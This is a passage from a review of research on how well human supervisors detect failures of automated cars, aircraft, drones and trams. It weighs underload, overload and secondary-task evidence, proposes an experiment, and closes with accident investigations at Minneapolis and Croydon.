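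These drivers took in more of the scenery, whereas reduced capacity would be expected to make them take in less. More likely, automation freed some of their attention and they turned it to the roadside. Jalal Eddine and colleagues also cite a study by Morando and others in which drivers looked at the road 76 per cent of the time when driving by hand and 64 per cent when the automation was on. Neither result shows that drivers miss failures, and on an empty road they may be able to look at billboards without much risk.

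Studies on real roads should provide the most relevant evidence, but their results conflict. In an hour-long study that McWilliams and Ward review, 22 people on a highway responded more slowly to a vibration when supervising the automation than when driving by hand, and they slowed further in the second half of the automated session. Their heart rates were also lower with the automation on. Other research links mind wandering to a higher heart rate, so McWilliams and Ward suggest that fatigue was a more likely cause than mind wandering. However, Stapel and colleagues found no effect of automation on heart rate or sleepiness in Tesla drivers on Dutch motorways. Their drives lasted only about ten minutes, which may have been too short for the drivers to tire.

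The methods used to study drivers' vigilance are also in question. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, noted that nobody had proved that detection tasks accurately measure changes in vigilance during partially automated driving on real roads. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and the tasks driving researchers use, and major differences in instructions and conditions between simulators and roads. A decline in vigilance in simulated fog may therefore be a poor predictor of vigilance on a motorway.

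The table sorts the main driving studies by what the experimenters changed.

| What differed | Study | Session | Outcome | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual or automated | Saxby and colleagues | 10 or 30 minutes | Slow response: supervisors slower to avoid a van | Low arousal or shrinking capacity; trust could also explain it |
| No automation, or automation available | Neubauer and colleagues | 35 minutes | Slow response, with similar workload | Low arousal or mind wandering |
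| Manual or automated, and speed | *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* | Six drives of 5 minutes | Proxy: smaller P3 with automation, no effect of speed | Shrinking capacity or low effort, but not low demand alone |
| Time only | *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* | 40 minutes | Missed hazards and slow responses | Depletion, but other views also predict a decline |
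| Rate and predictability of events | The foggy-drive experiment | 40 minutes | Missed hazards: more when monitoring was harder | Depletion |
| Manual or automated | Greenlee and colleagues | 40 minutes | Missed hazards and false alarms: supervisors deteriorated more | Low arousal or mind wandering |
| Manual or automated | Scanlon and colleagues | 60 minutes each | Missed hazards: no difference. Proxy: more eye closure with automation | Low arousal, but without harm to detection |
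| Manual or automated | Jalal Eddine and colleagues | 10 minutes each | Proxy: better memory for billboards with automation | Attention going elsewhere |

None of these studies isolates the effect of very low demand on failures that people must detect. The foggy-drive study is the only one that changed how much supervisors had to watch, and its easiest condition was still busy. The others either changed demand and control together or did not change demand at all.

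### Supervisors outside cars

Experiments in other fields have varied demand without changing who is in control, and they give little support to the idea that low demand alone causes misses. Szalma and Teo's students did best on the easiest monitoring task, and people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulations did well when they only had to monitor the gauges. Gouraud and colleagues' drone supervisors also caught most of the autopilot's errors. But the signals or failures in all of these tasks came no more than a few minutes apart, so the tasks may have been too demanding to cause underload.

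Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment had a single failure in half an hour, which is closer to real supervision. Both groups had just one thing to watch, but detection declined on the simple vigilance task and not on the engine display. Having little to do therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The simple task may have been more monotonous.

More recent work does not settle whether low demand by itself makes people miss automation failures. Bosch and colleagues' 2026 study tired train drivers with hard memory work, so it cannot show how undemanding supervision would have affected them.

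A person's role may matter as well as the demand, since Casner and Schooler's pilots seem to have had more unrelated thoughts when monitoring than when flying, although both roles were about equally undemanding. Motivation matters too. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment by Massar and colleagues in which people did better at a vigilance task, and stayed engaged for longer, when they were rewarded for good performance. Rewards don't change how often signals appear or how easy they are to see, so if they can improve detection, part of the problem with an undemanding watch is that people have little reason to keep trying.

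## How can both too little work and too many tasks harm monitoring?

In Parasuraman's flight simulations, people missed automation failures when they were busy. Young and Stanton's drivers seemed to handle failures badly because they had too little to do. Both findings could be right if the two groups were at opposite ends of the inverted-U curve, or if busy and idle supervisors fail in different ways. The findings may also seem to conflict only because the experiments differed in how long people watched, how often the automation failed and how much there was to look at.

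Any explanation also has to account for an awkward result in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. Over half an hour, detection declined on a simple vigilance task and when people did three flight tasks at once, but not when they monitored only the engine display.

### One curve with the studies at opposite ends

The inverted U seems to explain this result well if the simple task gave people too little to do, the three flight tasks gave them too much, and the engine display gave them about the right amount. But this explanation again places each group on the curve only after the results are known.

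The curve also doesn't easily explain the effect of time. Detection got worse over time both for people on the simple task and for people doing three tasks. Arousal theorists usually assume that arousal falls during a long watch. That would explain the decline on the simple task, because people would slide further down the left side of the curve. But people doing three tasks would start on the right side, with too much arousal, so a fall should have brought them closer to the peak and made them better at detecting the failure.

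A defender could reply that the strain of three tasks kept raising arousal, or that arousal fell so far past the peak of the curve that performance dropped on the other side. Either is possible, but only measuring arousal throughout the session could show which happened. Missed signals can't show this because, as *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* points out, people do worse on a detection task whether their workload is too low or too high.

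### Why two or three levels of workload are not enough

An experiment with two levels of workload can show only which level is better. With three levels, the middle one may come out best by chance, which would happen in about a third of experiments if workload made no difference. A middle score that is high by chance also makes both the rise before it and the fall after it look steeper. Three levels are also too few to distinguish a sharp peak from the plateau in Hancock and Warm's model.

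More workload levels help only if researchers analyse them properly. They usually fit a parabola and test whether its curvature is statistically significant. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, shows that this method can produce a false U, because a relation that rises and then levels off is also curved. In realistic conditions, it can do so every time.

Suppose people detect 60, 80, 88, 92 and 94 per cent of failures at five increasing levels of workload (invented figures). Detection rises with each increase in workload, but the best-fitting parabola peaks at 94.1 per cent between the fourth and fifth levels, then drops to 93.1 per cent at the fifth. Anyone who looked only at the fitted curve would conclude that the highest workload had started to impair detection.

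Simonsohn proposes fitting two straight lines, one to the low values and one to the high values. For an inverted U, the first line must rise and the second must fall, and both slopes must be statistically significant. A reader found that the test gave false positives about 20 per cent of the time when the data were noisier on one side than the other, and Simonsohn corrected the calculation to allow for this. The correction matters for monitoring because detection rates near 50 per cent vary much more by chance than rates near 95 per cent.

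Szalma and Teo used the older method to find their peak in throughput at about 16 events per minute. Only one of their four event rates was higher than that, so the evidence for a decline comes from that rate alone. They also found a significantly curved relation between event rate and engagement among students watching one position, but they describe engagement as levelling off at around 15 events per minute, not falling.

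Even convincing evidence of an inverted U would not establish its cause. Haans, Pieters and He (2016), in *Thinking about U*, reviewed 110 articles on business strategy and found that researchers often tested their curves incorrectly and gave too little causal argument for them. In monitoring, an inverted U could come from arousal or from two largely unrelated processes.

### Not looking, and looking without noticing

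A supervisor can miss a failure because she does not look at the right instrument before it is too late. She can also look straight at it and fail to notice that anything is wrong. If she can detect the failure only by looking, then:

detection = P(looks in time) × P(notices when looking)

The second probability covers only the occasions when she looks. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

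| Situation | Looks in time | Notices when looking | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, monitoring alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Monitoring alone, after an hour without events | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| After an hour, with a light related task | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| After an hour, with heavy unrelated tasks | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

After an hour, detection rises from 0.54 to 0.77 with a light task and falls to 0.41 with heavy ones. This inverted U comes from changes in how often the supervisor looks and how much she notices when she does, not from a single quantity called arousal. The light task makes her look slightly less often but notice much more when she looks. The heavy tasks draw her eyes away without improving her noticing, since she already notices most of what she looks at. Detection peaks at the workload where a little more work would reduce looking by the same proportion as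 it improved noticing.

The table also shows how experimenters could disagree about extra tasks and both be right. Suppose a fresh supervisor with the light task looks in time with a probability of 0.85 and notices the failure when she does with a probability of 0.95. She detects 0.81 of failures, compared with 0.90 if she has nothing else to do. The extra task would therefore seem harmful in a short experiment and helpful in a long one.

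Multiplying the probability of looking by the probability of noticing gives the detection rate, whatever caused the misses. A detection rate of 0.54 could come from a 0.60 probability of looking and a 0.90 probability of noticing, or the reverse. The explanation can be tested only if it also claims that too little work mainly reduces noticing and too many tasks mainly reduce looking. To check this, an experimenter has to record where people look.

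### Evidence for two separate failures

Research on pilots suggests that looking at an instrument should be distinguished from noticing a change on it. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) describes a model in which attention depends on how prominent an event is, how much effort it takes to look at it, how much the pilot expects it and how much it matters. The model's predictions of where pilots look correlated at 0.85 with how they divided their attention across an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. The model also predicts whether and how quickly pilots notice a change on the instruments, and in a different study those predictions correlated at over 0.95 with the results across conditions. Neither test compared idle pilots with busy ones, so they do not show which level of work leads pilots to miss a change because they didn't look, and which leads them to look without noticing it.

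*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft moving onto the runway. The results include likely examples of both failures. Some pilots had a display inside the cockpit that showed their flight path as a road in the sky. It drew their eyes down, and they were more likely to miss things outside. Other pilots had a head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the windscreen so that they can read it while facing forward. They still missed 36 per cent of unexpected events outside, compared with 27 per cent for pilots without the display. Facing forward was evidently not enough for them to notice these events, although the projected symbols may simply have hidden some of what they needed to see.

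The weakest part of the explanation is the claim that too little work barely affects whether people look. Two studies found failures to look among drivers with little to do. In Jalal Eddine and colleagues' simulator, drivers supervising automation were more likely to look at billboards. In Scanlon and colleagues' experiment, supervisors had their eyes closed two to three times as much as manual drivers did.

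Too many tasks can also make people miss things. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* links over-engagement to inattentional blindness and deafness, in which a person absorbed in one thing fails to see or hear another. A busy supervisor might therefore look at a failed gauge without noticing the failure. The table gives her the same chance of noticing it as someone with a light task, which is probably too high.

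The awkward result can be explained with some added assumptions. People doing the simple task had little reason to look elsewhere, so their detection probably declined because they stopped noticing signals. People with three tasks may have looked at the engine display less as they learned to leave it to the automation. Monitoring the engine display alone might have been varied enough to keep people noticing. But this explanation came after the fact, it allows both the chance of looking and the chance of noticing to be adjusted to fit, and there is no record of where anyone looked.

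It also doesn't show how long a complex display protects people. All 40 of Thackray and Touchstone's students, with or without the aid, spotted the first pair that the aid missed, but only 31 spotted the last one, near the end of two hours. A complex display may delay the decline without preventing it, although the last pair may just have been harder to spot.

### Session length, rare failures and complex displays

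The studies may disagree mainly because their monitoring periods were so different. The people who did well when monitoring was their only task seldom waited more than about ten minutes for something to detect, so their results are weak evidence of how well a supervisor would monitor a machine that has run for months without a fault.

Rare events seem to be easier to miss. In the studies that Wickens, Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 48 per cent of unexpected events that were the first or only one in the experiment, and 29 per cent of later ones. Averaging results over several staged failures may therefore greatly overestimate how well people would detect the first failure of a reliable machine.

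However, the difference came entirely from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50 per cent of first events and 23 per cent of later ones. They missed 41 per cent of both first and later events inside the cockpit. Many of the studies of first events outside the window also used the display that drew pilots' eyes down, which may have inflated the 50 per cent figure. Signs of an automation failure often appear on the instruments, so rarity may matter less for noticing them than the overall figures suggest.

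In the same data, pilots missed 47 per cent of unexpected events in cruise flight, 39 per cent on approach and 20 per cent while taxiing. Cruise is usually the quietest of these phases, so quiet periods may be dangerous. But Wickens, Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots expect trouble more when they are near an airport. Expectation and workload changed together, so these figures cannot separate their effects. The miss rate during departure was 50 per cent, but it came from one study of eight pilots.

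The failure's rarity and the session length can't explain the awkward result, because all three groups were looking for one failure in sessions of the same length. The remaining explanations are the display, the number of tasks, or something that varied with them, such as how interesting the job was. Complexity helped people in that experiment but harmed them in Szalma and Teo's, where students' detection at the slowest event rate fell from 95 per cent with one position to 55 per cent with eight.

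These results may be compatible. Having more to watch makes each signal harder to find from the start, but it may also slow the decline over time. Szalma and Teo's 12-minute sessions showed the added difficulty but were probably too short to show a slower decline. Their students scored higher on worry, which on the questionnaire includes thoughts unrelated to the task, when they had fewer positions to watch. This suggests that their minds were already less settled on the easiest task. They still caught nearly every signal, perhaps because each pair of digits stayed on the screen for two and a half seconds.

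Their experiment also shows how hard it is to change demand alone. The number of signals stayed the same, so signals made up a smaller share of events at the faster rates, and students may have expected them less. Szalma and Teo reply that earlier research found an effect of event rate even when signals made up an equal share of events.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter could have people supervise the same set of gauges, with equally reliable automation, for 90 minutes. The display would never change. Each person would also answer messages arriving at one of five rates, for example none, one every ten minutes, one every two minutes, two a minute or ten a minute. For some people the messages would concern the gauges, and for others something unrelated on another part of the screen. The automation would fail once,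 after 10 minutes for half the participants and after 80 minutes for the rest.

The experimenter would first test the messages on other people to measure the workload at each rate and check that related and unrelated messages were equally demanding. Defenders of the inverted U would then have to predict where the peak is before seeing the results. If only arousal matters, related and unrelated messages that are equally stimulating should have the same effect, but if people fail because they don't look, the unrelated messages should do more harm.

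Eye tracking would show whether a person who missed the failure had looked at the failed gauge. It would also measure, without further failures, how often people look at that gauge. If a failure stays visible for ten seconds, the experimenter can count how many ten-second stretches of the recording include a look at the gauge. The experimenter needs the failure itself only to estimate the chance of noticing.

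Thought probes would help explain why someone looked without noticing. Pupil size could not, because *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* cites evidence that pupils narrow both when people's minds wander and when they are too absorbed in a task to hear a sound. The probes should stop several minutes before the failure, and some participants should get none, in case the questions act as reminders.

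| Explanation | Late failure, no messages | Late failure, ten messages a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One arousal curve | More misses, with low arousal; caffeine helps | More misses, with high arousal; caffeine does harm |
| Two separate failures | People look at the gauge but do not respond | People do not look at the gauge in time |
| Time and rarity, not low demand | About as many misses as with a few messages | More misses if the messages compete for attention |

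Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose the true detection rates were 54 per cent with no messages and 77 per cent with a few, as in the illustrative table. An experimenter would need about 66 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding that difference, and more if the difference were smaller. Testing five message rates at two failure times would take ten groups, or 660 people, and including both kinds of message would nearly double that number.

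No known study has combined all these features. Szalma and Teo came closest on the range of demand, with 16 combinations of event rate and number of positions, but their sessions were short and their signals were frequent. Gouraud and colleagues had people supervise for 45 minutes and report their thoughts, but varied the autopilot's reliability instead of the demand. Molloy and Parasuraman made the failure suitably rare, but their groups differed in both the display and the number of tasks.

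An experimenter would also have to make the easiest level undemanding enough to cause underload. Szalma and Teo's students rated their workload at 23 out of 100 on the easiest task, while the Tesla owners in Stapel and colleagues' study averaged 10 on a quiet motorway with the automation on. The two groups may have used the scale differently, but an experiment with no workload ratings below 23 could miss the part of the curve where underload begins.

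## Does a moderate second activity keep supervisors alert?

People given a second activity often feel less tired and, when driving, hold their lane better, but there is much less evidence that they catch more automation failures. A second activity should help if supervisors miss failures because they have too little to do. Researchers have tried quizzes, phone calls and word games, mostly on drivers in simulators.

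Giving supervisors a second activity also tests the theories, which disagree about whether extra work should help. Suppose a driver has been supervising the automation for an hour, and the experimenter either gives her a spoken quiz or asks her to describe the traffic aloud.

| View | Spoken quiz | Commentary on the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Low arousal | Helps if it is lively enough | Helps if it is equally lively |
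| Shrinking capacity | Helps by raising demand, though perhaps not if seeing and hearing draw on separate pools | Helps, because it also makes her use her eyes |
| Mind wandering | May only replace one distraction with another | Helps, because it keeps her thoughts on the road |
| Depletion | Harms, because it uses up attention faster | Harms for the same reason |
| Competing tasks | Harms by drawing attention from the automation | Harms less, because she has to watch the road anyway |

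A benefit from a second activity would count against the depletion and competing-tasks views, but it would not show which of the other three views is right. Depletion theorists could still accept a short-lived benefit if the activity gave the driver a rest from watching.

An older result counts against the depletion explanation. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) cites a 2002 simulator experiment by Matthews and Desmond in which tired drivers performed worse only when the driving was undemanding. If fatigue had depleted their attention, their performance should have dropped most when the driving was hard.

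### Talking on a long, dull drive

In 2009, Gershon and colleagues had ten people drive a monotonous simulated road twice, for 140 minutes each time. In one drive, a trivia game started after an hour. The drivers felt more alert and drove better with the game, but only while they were playing it.

In *Potential benefits and costs of concurrent task engagement to maintain vigilance*, Atchley and Chan (2011) found that a simple word task improved people's driving when they did it near the end of a monotonous drive of about half an hour, but not when they did it throughout.

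*A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness* (Atchley, Chan and Gregersen, 2014) extended the drive to 90 minutes. Four groups of ten drove by hand along a straight, quiet highway. In the word task, drivers heard a word every few seconds and replied with the first word that came to mind. The researchers measured how much each car wandered within its lane, and afterwards asked the drivers which billboards they remembered.

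| Group | Variation in lane position in the last ten minutes | Billboards recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No second activity | 0.55 m | 64% |
| Radio show | 0.46 m | 49% |
| Word task at intervals throughout | 0.49 m | 34% |
| Word task in the last ten minutes only | 0.38 m | 64% |

When the late group began the word task, its lane variation dropped from 0.51 to 0.38 metres, a very large effect (2.6 standard deviations). The drivers' brain activity also changed in the direction researchers associate with greater engagement. But all four groups reported feeling much less engaged after the drive, and the late group's ratings were not significantly higher than the others'.

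Two features of the study make the advantage of starting late less certain. The researchers had to exclude 29 of their 69 drivers, mostly for technical reasons. The group that did the word task throughout did it for only two minutes in each later ten-minute block. If the late group talked for the whole last block, it may have done better because it talked more rather than because the task was still fresh.

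Steadier steering may not mean that a driver is more alert. In the first 20 minutes, when nobody should have been very tired, people doing the word task already held their lane better than people who were only driving, although their brain activity showed no matching difference. Atchley and colleagues suggest that talking steadied their steering by making them less aware of small drifts, so they made fewer unnecessary corrections.

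Chan and Atchley, in *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued*, had twelve people each do three 90-minute drives: one in silence, one while listening to short stories and retelling them at intervals, and one with the stories only at the end. Starting the stories late reduced lane variation from 49 to 41 centimetres, but people did about equally well when they had been retelling stories throughout. In the last block, they followed the car in front at about 33 metres when they had retold stories throughout, compared with 38 metres when the stories started late. At 75 miles per hour, the shorter gap left them about a second to react.

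### Less tired, but no quicker to brake

These drivers all steered by hand, and nobody tested whether they would notice a machine malfunctioning. The 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* distinguishes alertness, a general readiness to react, from vigilance, which is directed at a particular thing. A lively phone call could make a supervisor more alert while drawing her attention away from the automation.

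*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* reports a larger experiment that included automation, in which 180 students drove a simulator for 45 minutes. For the first 40 minutes, a third drove by hand, a third steered while the simulator controlled the speed, and the rest supervised while it did both. In each group, some students answered trivia questions for two ten-minute periods, some talked on a hands-free phone about a near-accident they had had, and some did neither. After 40 minutes, everyone drove by hand and stopped talking, and two minutes later a van pulled out in front of them.

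Both activities reduced the increase in tiredness, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in how tired students became. They also improved lane keeping among students who were steering, but neither made students brake sooner. In all, 118 of the 180 students hit the van, about as often with a second activity as without one.

Automation, by contrast, did slow braking. Thirteen of the 60 students who had been supervising full automation never braked, compared with three of the 60 who had driven by hand throughout. The supervisors had all been driving by hand for two minutes by then, so they can't have been waiting for the car to brake or reaching for the controls. Automation had not made them more tired than the manual drivers, which may be why an activity that relieved tiredness did not speed up their braking.

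The test may also have been too hard. About two-thirds of the students crashed, so many of them might have hit the van even if they had been fully alert. With 60 students in each condition, the experiment was likely to detect only a change of about 25 percentage points or more in the crash rate. The activities had also stopped two minutes before the van appeared. If the benefits of an activity end when it does, as Gershon and colleagues found, braking should not have improved.

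Yet *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* also describes an earlier experiment by Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby, in which texting or talking during the automated part of a drive did prevent slow braking after drivers took over. In another experiment, a phone conversation that began right after the takeover made no difference. It isn't clear why the results differ, since the 180 students had also talked during the automated part.

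Another study compared a touchscreen quiz with a monotonous monitoring task on the same screen. People who did the quiz braked sooner for a crashed car in their lane, but they felt just as sleepy as the others. Drivers can also feel less tired without braking sooner. Together, these findings count against the idea that a second activity works simply by waking people up.

The automation itself did not fail in any of these braking tests. The 180 students did have to watch for a symbol that signalled a pretend automation failure about every ten minutes. Their responses would have been a more direct test of monitoring, but the published analyses cover only braking and lane keeping. *Boring and Demanding* suggests that a secondary task may help to reduce the decline in vigilance during partially automated driving. The 2025 trial by Mosaferchi and colleagues gave every student a Rubik's cube puzzle,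 so it cannot show whether the puzzle was better than having nothing to do.

### Four hours of watching drones

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied a much longer watch, in which people supervised several simulated drones for four hours and had to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time, often by phones, books or snacks. The best performer spent most of the session attending to the drones. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1 per cent lower, because he kept switching his attention back to the drones. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session.

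The study does not show that operators perform better with a little distraction, although MIT's news office reported it that way in *Driving drones can be a drag*. Nobody assigned the distractions, so people who were good at the job may simply have known when they could safely look away. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, a thesis on what seems to be the same experiment, found that people who paid more attention to the drones generally performed better, and that low workload did not necessarily lower performance.

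The simulation required people's input about 5 per cent of the time, but they spent 11 per cent of the time interacting with it, which is some evidence that they wanted more to do. Cummings suggested that occasional busywork might help operators stay engaged.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to give other people the second-best performer's habit. Nine students supervised drones in two four-hour sessions, and in one session they heard chimes that became more and less frequent in a regular cycle. The chimes did not significantly change attention or performance, and average scores were somewhat lower with them. Some students found the chimes confusing when they were already working on the task.

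The most distracted student paid more attention when the chimes were more frequent. His score was above the students' average with chimes and below their average without them, although his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which came first. One student's results are very weak evidence. The students were also competing for a 250-dollar gift card and were distracted for only 12 per cent of the time, so most of them had little need for a reminder.

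### When the activity becomes the distraction

The obvious objection is that a second activity can become the very distraction it was meant to prevent. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how inattentive the supervisor already is. The supervisor in the earlier illustration detected only 0.54 of failures after an hour alone, mainly because she often looked without noticing. If a second activity raises her chance of noticing to 0.90, she comes out ahead as long as her chance of looking in time stays above 0.60:

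0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

A fresh supervisor who already notices 95 per cent of what she looks at has much less to gain from a second activity. Even an activity that made her notice everything would do harm if it reduced her chance of looking from 0.95 to below about 0.90. This may be why a task introduced late sometimes works better than one that runs throughout.

Laboratory vigilance experiments generally support the objection. *Is semantic vigilance impaired by narrative memory* (2018) lists many studies in which people did worse at two tasks together than at one, whatever kinds of task were combined. Chan (2008), in *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task*, also found strong interference in two experiments, although people who did both tasks throughout improved.

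The kind of second task matters too. In 2004, Caggiano and Parasuraman had people watch for a visual, spatial signal while holding either spatial or verbal information in memory. Detection declined over time with the spatial memory task but not with the verbal one. A designer might therefore prefer a spoken activity to an on-screen one, which would also take the supervisor's eyes off the machine.

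But a task that lets drivers keep their eyes on the road can still reduce what they take in. Atchley and colleagues' word task never required drivers to look away, yet those who did it throughout the drive recalled about half as many billboards as those with no task. The group given the task only late in the drive had good recall, but this is weak evidence that talking was harmless, because these drivers passed most of the billboards in silence. Forgetting a billboard is not dangerous in itself, but a driver who fails to take in a large sign might also fail to take in a hazard.

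A very brief second activity might interfere little with monitoring. In *Brief and rare mental breaks keep you focused* (2011), people remembered some digits while they did a visual monitoring task. Their detection declined steeply if they had to recall the digits only at the end, but not if the experimenters occasionally asked for them during the task. This is hard to explain if monitoring uses up attention, because the people whose detection did not decline had more to do. Briefly turning to something else may have renewed their focus on the task.

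Crash statistics on phone use while driving are mixed. Chan and Atchley cite a study that found a fourfold increase in crash risk when drivers talked on the phone, but also commercial vehicle records in which phone conversations were associated with fewer accidents. Truck drivers may benefit more because they spend long periods on dull roads. They may also choose to make calls when the road is quiet and a crash is already unlikely.

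### Tying the activity to the main task

Young accepts that supervisors may need more to do, but argues that an added task should be related to the main one, especially where safety is at stake. He suggests that a driver supervising automation could give a spoken commentary. She would have to look at the traffic to describe it, whereas a quiz about films gives her no reason to look at the road.

Even a second task related to driving can fail to help the driver notice that the automation has failed. She might report that the car in front is braking without realising that her own car is not. Asking her to predict what the automation will do next might work better, since a failure would then contradict her prediction. But she would have to make predictions often enough to catch a sudden failure, which could become as tiring as driving by hand.

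Keeping a log is a simpler option. Atchley and colleagues cite a 1985 simulator study by Drory in which people who periodically read out the odometer during a seven-hour drive performed better than people who did not. This result may still be consistent with Bainbridge's warning that operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Drory's drivers were controlling the vehicle themselves, so the task may have kept them awake without making them think about the readings. The odometer also has little to do with road hazards, so the result does not show that the task helped because it was related to driving.

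Chong and Baldwin describe a study by Bier and colleagues that also turned driving itself into a game, with rewards for steering well and avoiding hazards. The drivers tired later, stayed in their lane better and were less prone to accidents. But they too were driving by hand, and the rewards gave them a reason to try harder as well as more to think about. A similar game for supervisors would have to reward them for noticing things, since the car steers itself.

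None of these studies compared a related activity with an equally interesting and demanding unrelated one, so Young's advice rests mainly on the reasonable argument that a related activity is less likely to draw attention away from the machine.

Young would prefer designers to remove the problem rather than leave supervisors to cope with it. Where designers cannot do this, he mentions periodic manual control, which has been recommended after some accident investigations. Atchley and colleagues think the best option for drivers who are already tired is to stop for a rest or a nap.

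## What aviation and rail accidents show about underload

Investigators have blamed several serious transport accidents on low workload, with varying confidence. Their reports are good evidence that people can lose track of a quiet job, even one they have done safely for years. But tiredness, distraction or poor displays could also explain much of what went wrong, and accidents alone cannot show how much a quiet period raises the risk.

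### An airliner that flew past its destination

On 21 October 2009, two pilots were flying a Northwest Airlines Airbus from San Diego to Minneapolis with 144 passengers. In cruise, the aircraft followed the route the captain had programmed. The pilots had to listen to the radio, change frequency when air traffic controllers told them to, and track the flight's progress. They were out of radio contact for an hour and 17 minutes and flew past Minneapolis before they noticed.

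According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the first officer read back a new frequency correctly but probably never pressed the button to activate it. At about that time, the captain left for a toilet break and a flight attendant came into the cockpit, which may have interrupted the first officer. After dinner, the pilots discussed a confusing new system for requesting work schedules and opened their laptops, against airline policy. They missed eight text messages from the airline and at least nine alerts about the aircraft's position. They realised where they were only when a flight attendant called to ask about their arrival.

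The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilots' failure to monitor the flight after unrelated conversation and activities distracted them, and did not name underload. Fatigue seems unlikely, since both pilots had been off duty for two days before the trip, reported a normal night's sleep and said that neither had dozed off. However, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, so investigators could not use it to check this account.

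The captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes. But the airline sent its first message about 40 minutes before the pilots called, and a simulator reconstruction showed that the message alert would have stayed lit until someone acknowledged it. Either the conversation lasted much longer than he thought or something else also kept the pilots from looking. Their lapse was easier because none of the alerts made a sound and the laptops could block the main flight instruments.

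Low workload may have contributed by giving the pilots time to talk. But they had a practical reason to discuss the new system, so their conversation doesn't show that they were bored or that their attentional capacity had shrunk. The same doubt applies to the 2018 crash in Tempe, in which a pedestrian was killed by an Uber test vehicle whose safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone.

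The air traffic controllers were also slow to react. They told the NTSB that aircraft often dropped out of contact, sometimes several times in a shift, and usually resumed contact quickly. The NTSB thought this had probably made them complacent. Underload does not seem to explain their delay, since one of them was busy sequencing traffic into Phoenix and did not remember the flight afterwards.

### A tram driver who missed his braking point

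On 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, was travelling at 73 km/h when it entered a curve with a 20 km/h limit, and it overturned. Seven people died and 19 were seriously injured. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) calculated that the tram would have overturned at any speed above 49 km/h.

RAIB's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) reconstructs the minute before the accident. It was dark and raining heavily. After a sharp bend, the driver accelerated to about 80 km/h and then had very little to do for 49 seconds while the tram ran through a row of three tunnels. No other stretch of the network left drivers with so little to do for so long. He normally began braking at the second gap between the tunnels, 340 metres before the curve where the tram overturned, but this time he passed it with the power still on. He braked for less than a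 second about 185 metres before the curve, then braked again at 57 metres, when it was too late for normal braking to prevent the accident.

RAIB calls a factor "probable" if it considers it highly likely, and "possible" if there is some evidence for it but much less certainty. It judged that underload had probably made the driver lose awareness of his task, and that he had possibly fallen asleep for a moment. These explanations overlap, because RAIB also thought that underload could cause such a microsleep, even in someone who was not tired.

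Some evidence suggests that the driver was tired. His shift had started at 04:53, and his phone alarm had gone off at 03:20. Someone, presumably the driver, had downloaded a work document on the phone at about 23:00 the night before. He said he usually slept five and a half to six hours before these early shifts and felt normally rested. RAIB suspected a microsleep partly because it could find no other explanation for why he lost awareness on a route he had managed for about eight years.

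Poor visual cues are a serious alternative explanation. In the dark, the two gaps between the tunnels were hard to see and looked alike. The driver said he had become disorientated and thought he was travelling in the opposite direction, though RAIB warned that he was distressed and may have been trying to make sense of what he had done. Nine days earlier, another driver had mistaken the second gap for the first and taken the same curve at more than 45 km/h. Of the 59 drivers who returned a RAIB questionnaire, 21 had missed their usual braking point in the tunnels at least once. Low workload might also have caused these lapses, but even an alert driver could have lost his place there. RAIB found no evidence that a phone, the radio or anything else had distracted the driver in the accident, although the tram's security cameras were not working.

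The driver was 14 minutes into his journey, after a break of about six minutes at the terminus, so a decline over a long watch is an unlikely explanation. Young and Stanton's finding that capacity falls within a minute fits the timing better, but this driver faced no sudden emergency. He only had to recognise where he was and brake as usual. Mind wandering or a microsleep would explain his failure to do so more directly.

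The Croydon accident is also relevant to Young's claim that underload is mainly tied to automation. The driver drove by sight and had to brake for the curve himself, but the tram had cruise control. RAIB concluded that the cruise control was probably holding the tram's speed from near the entrance to the first tunnel, although the recorder could not distinguish cruise control from ordinary power. The accident is therefore not a clear example of monotony without automation.

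Still, cruise control may have made little difference. The driver normally let the tram coast through the tunnels, which slope gently downhill, and coasting requires as little attention as using cruise control. No automatic system was supposed to slow the tram for the curve, so reliance on one cannot explain why he missed his braking point. Croydon is therefore at least a partial counterexample to the view that underload needs automation.

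RAIB's diagnosis may not be independent support for Young's ideas. Young was a RAIB inspector from 2012 to 2023, so the branch had a leading proponent of underload on its staff when it investigated the accident.

### A passenger caught in the train doors

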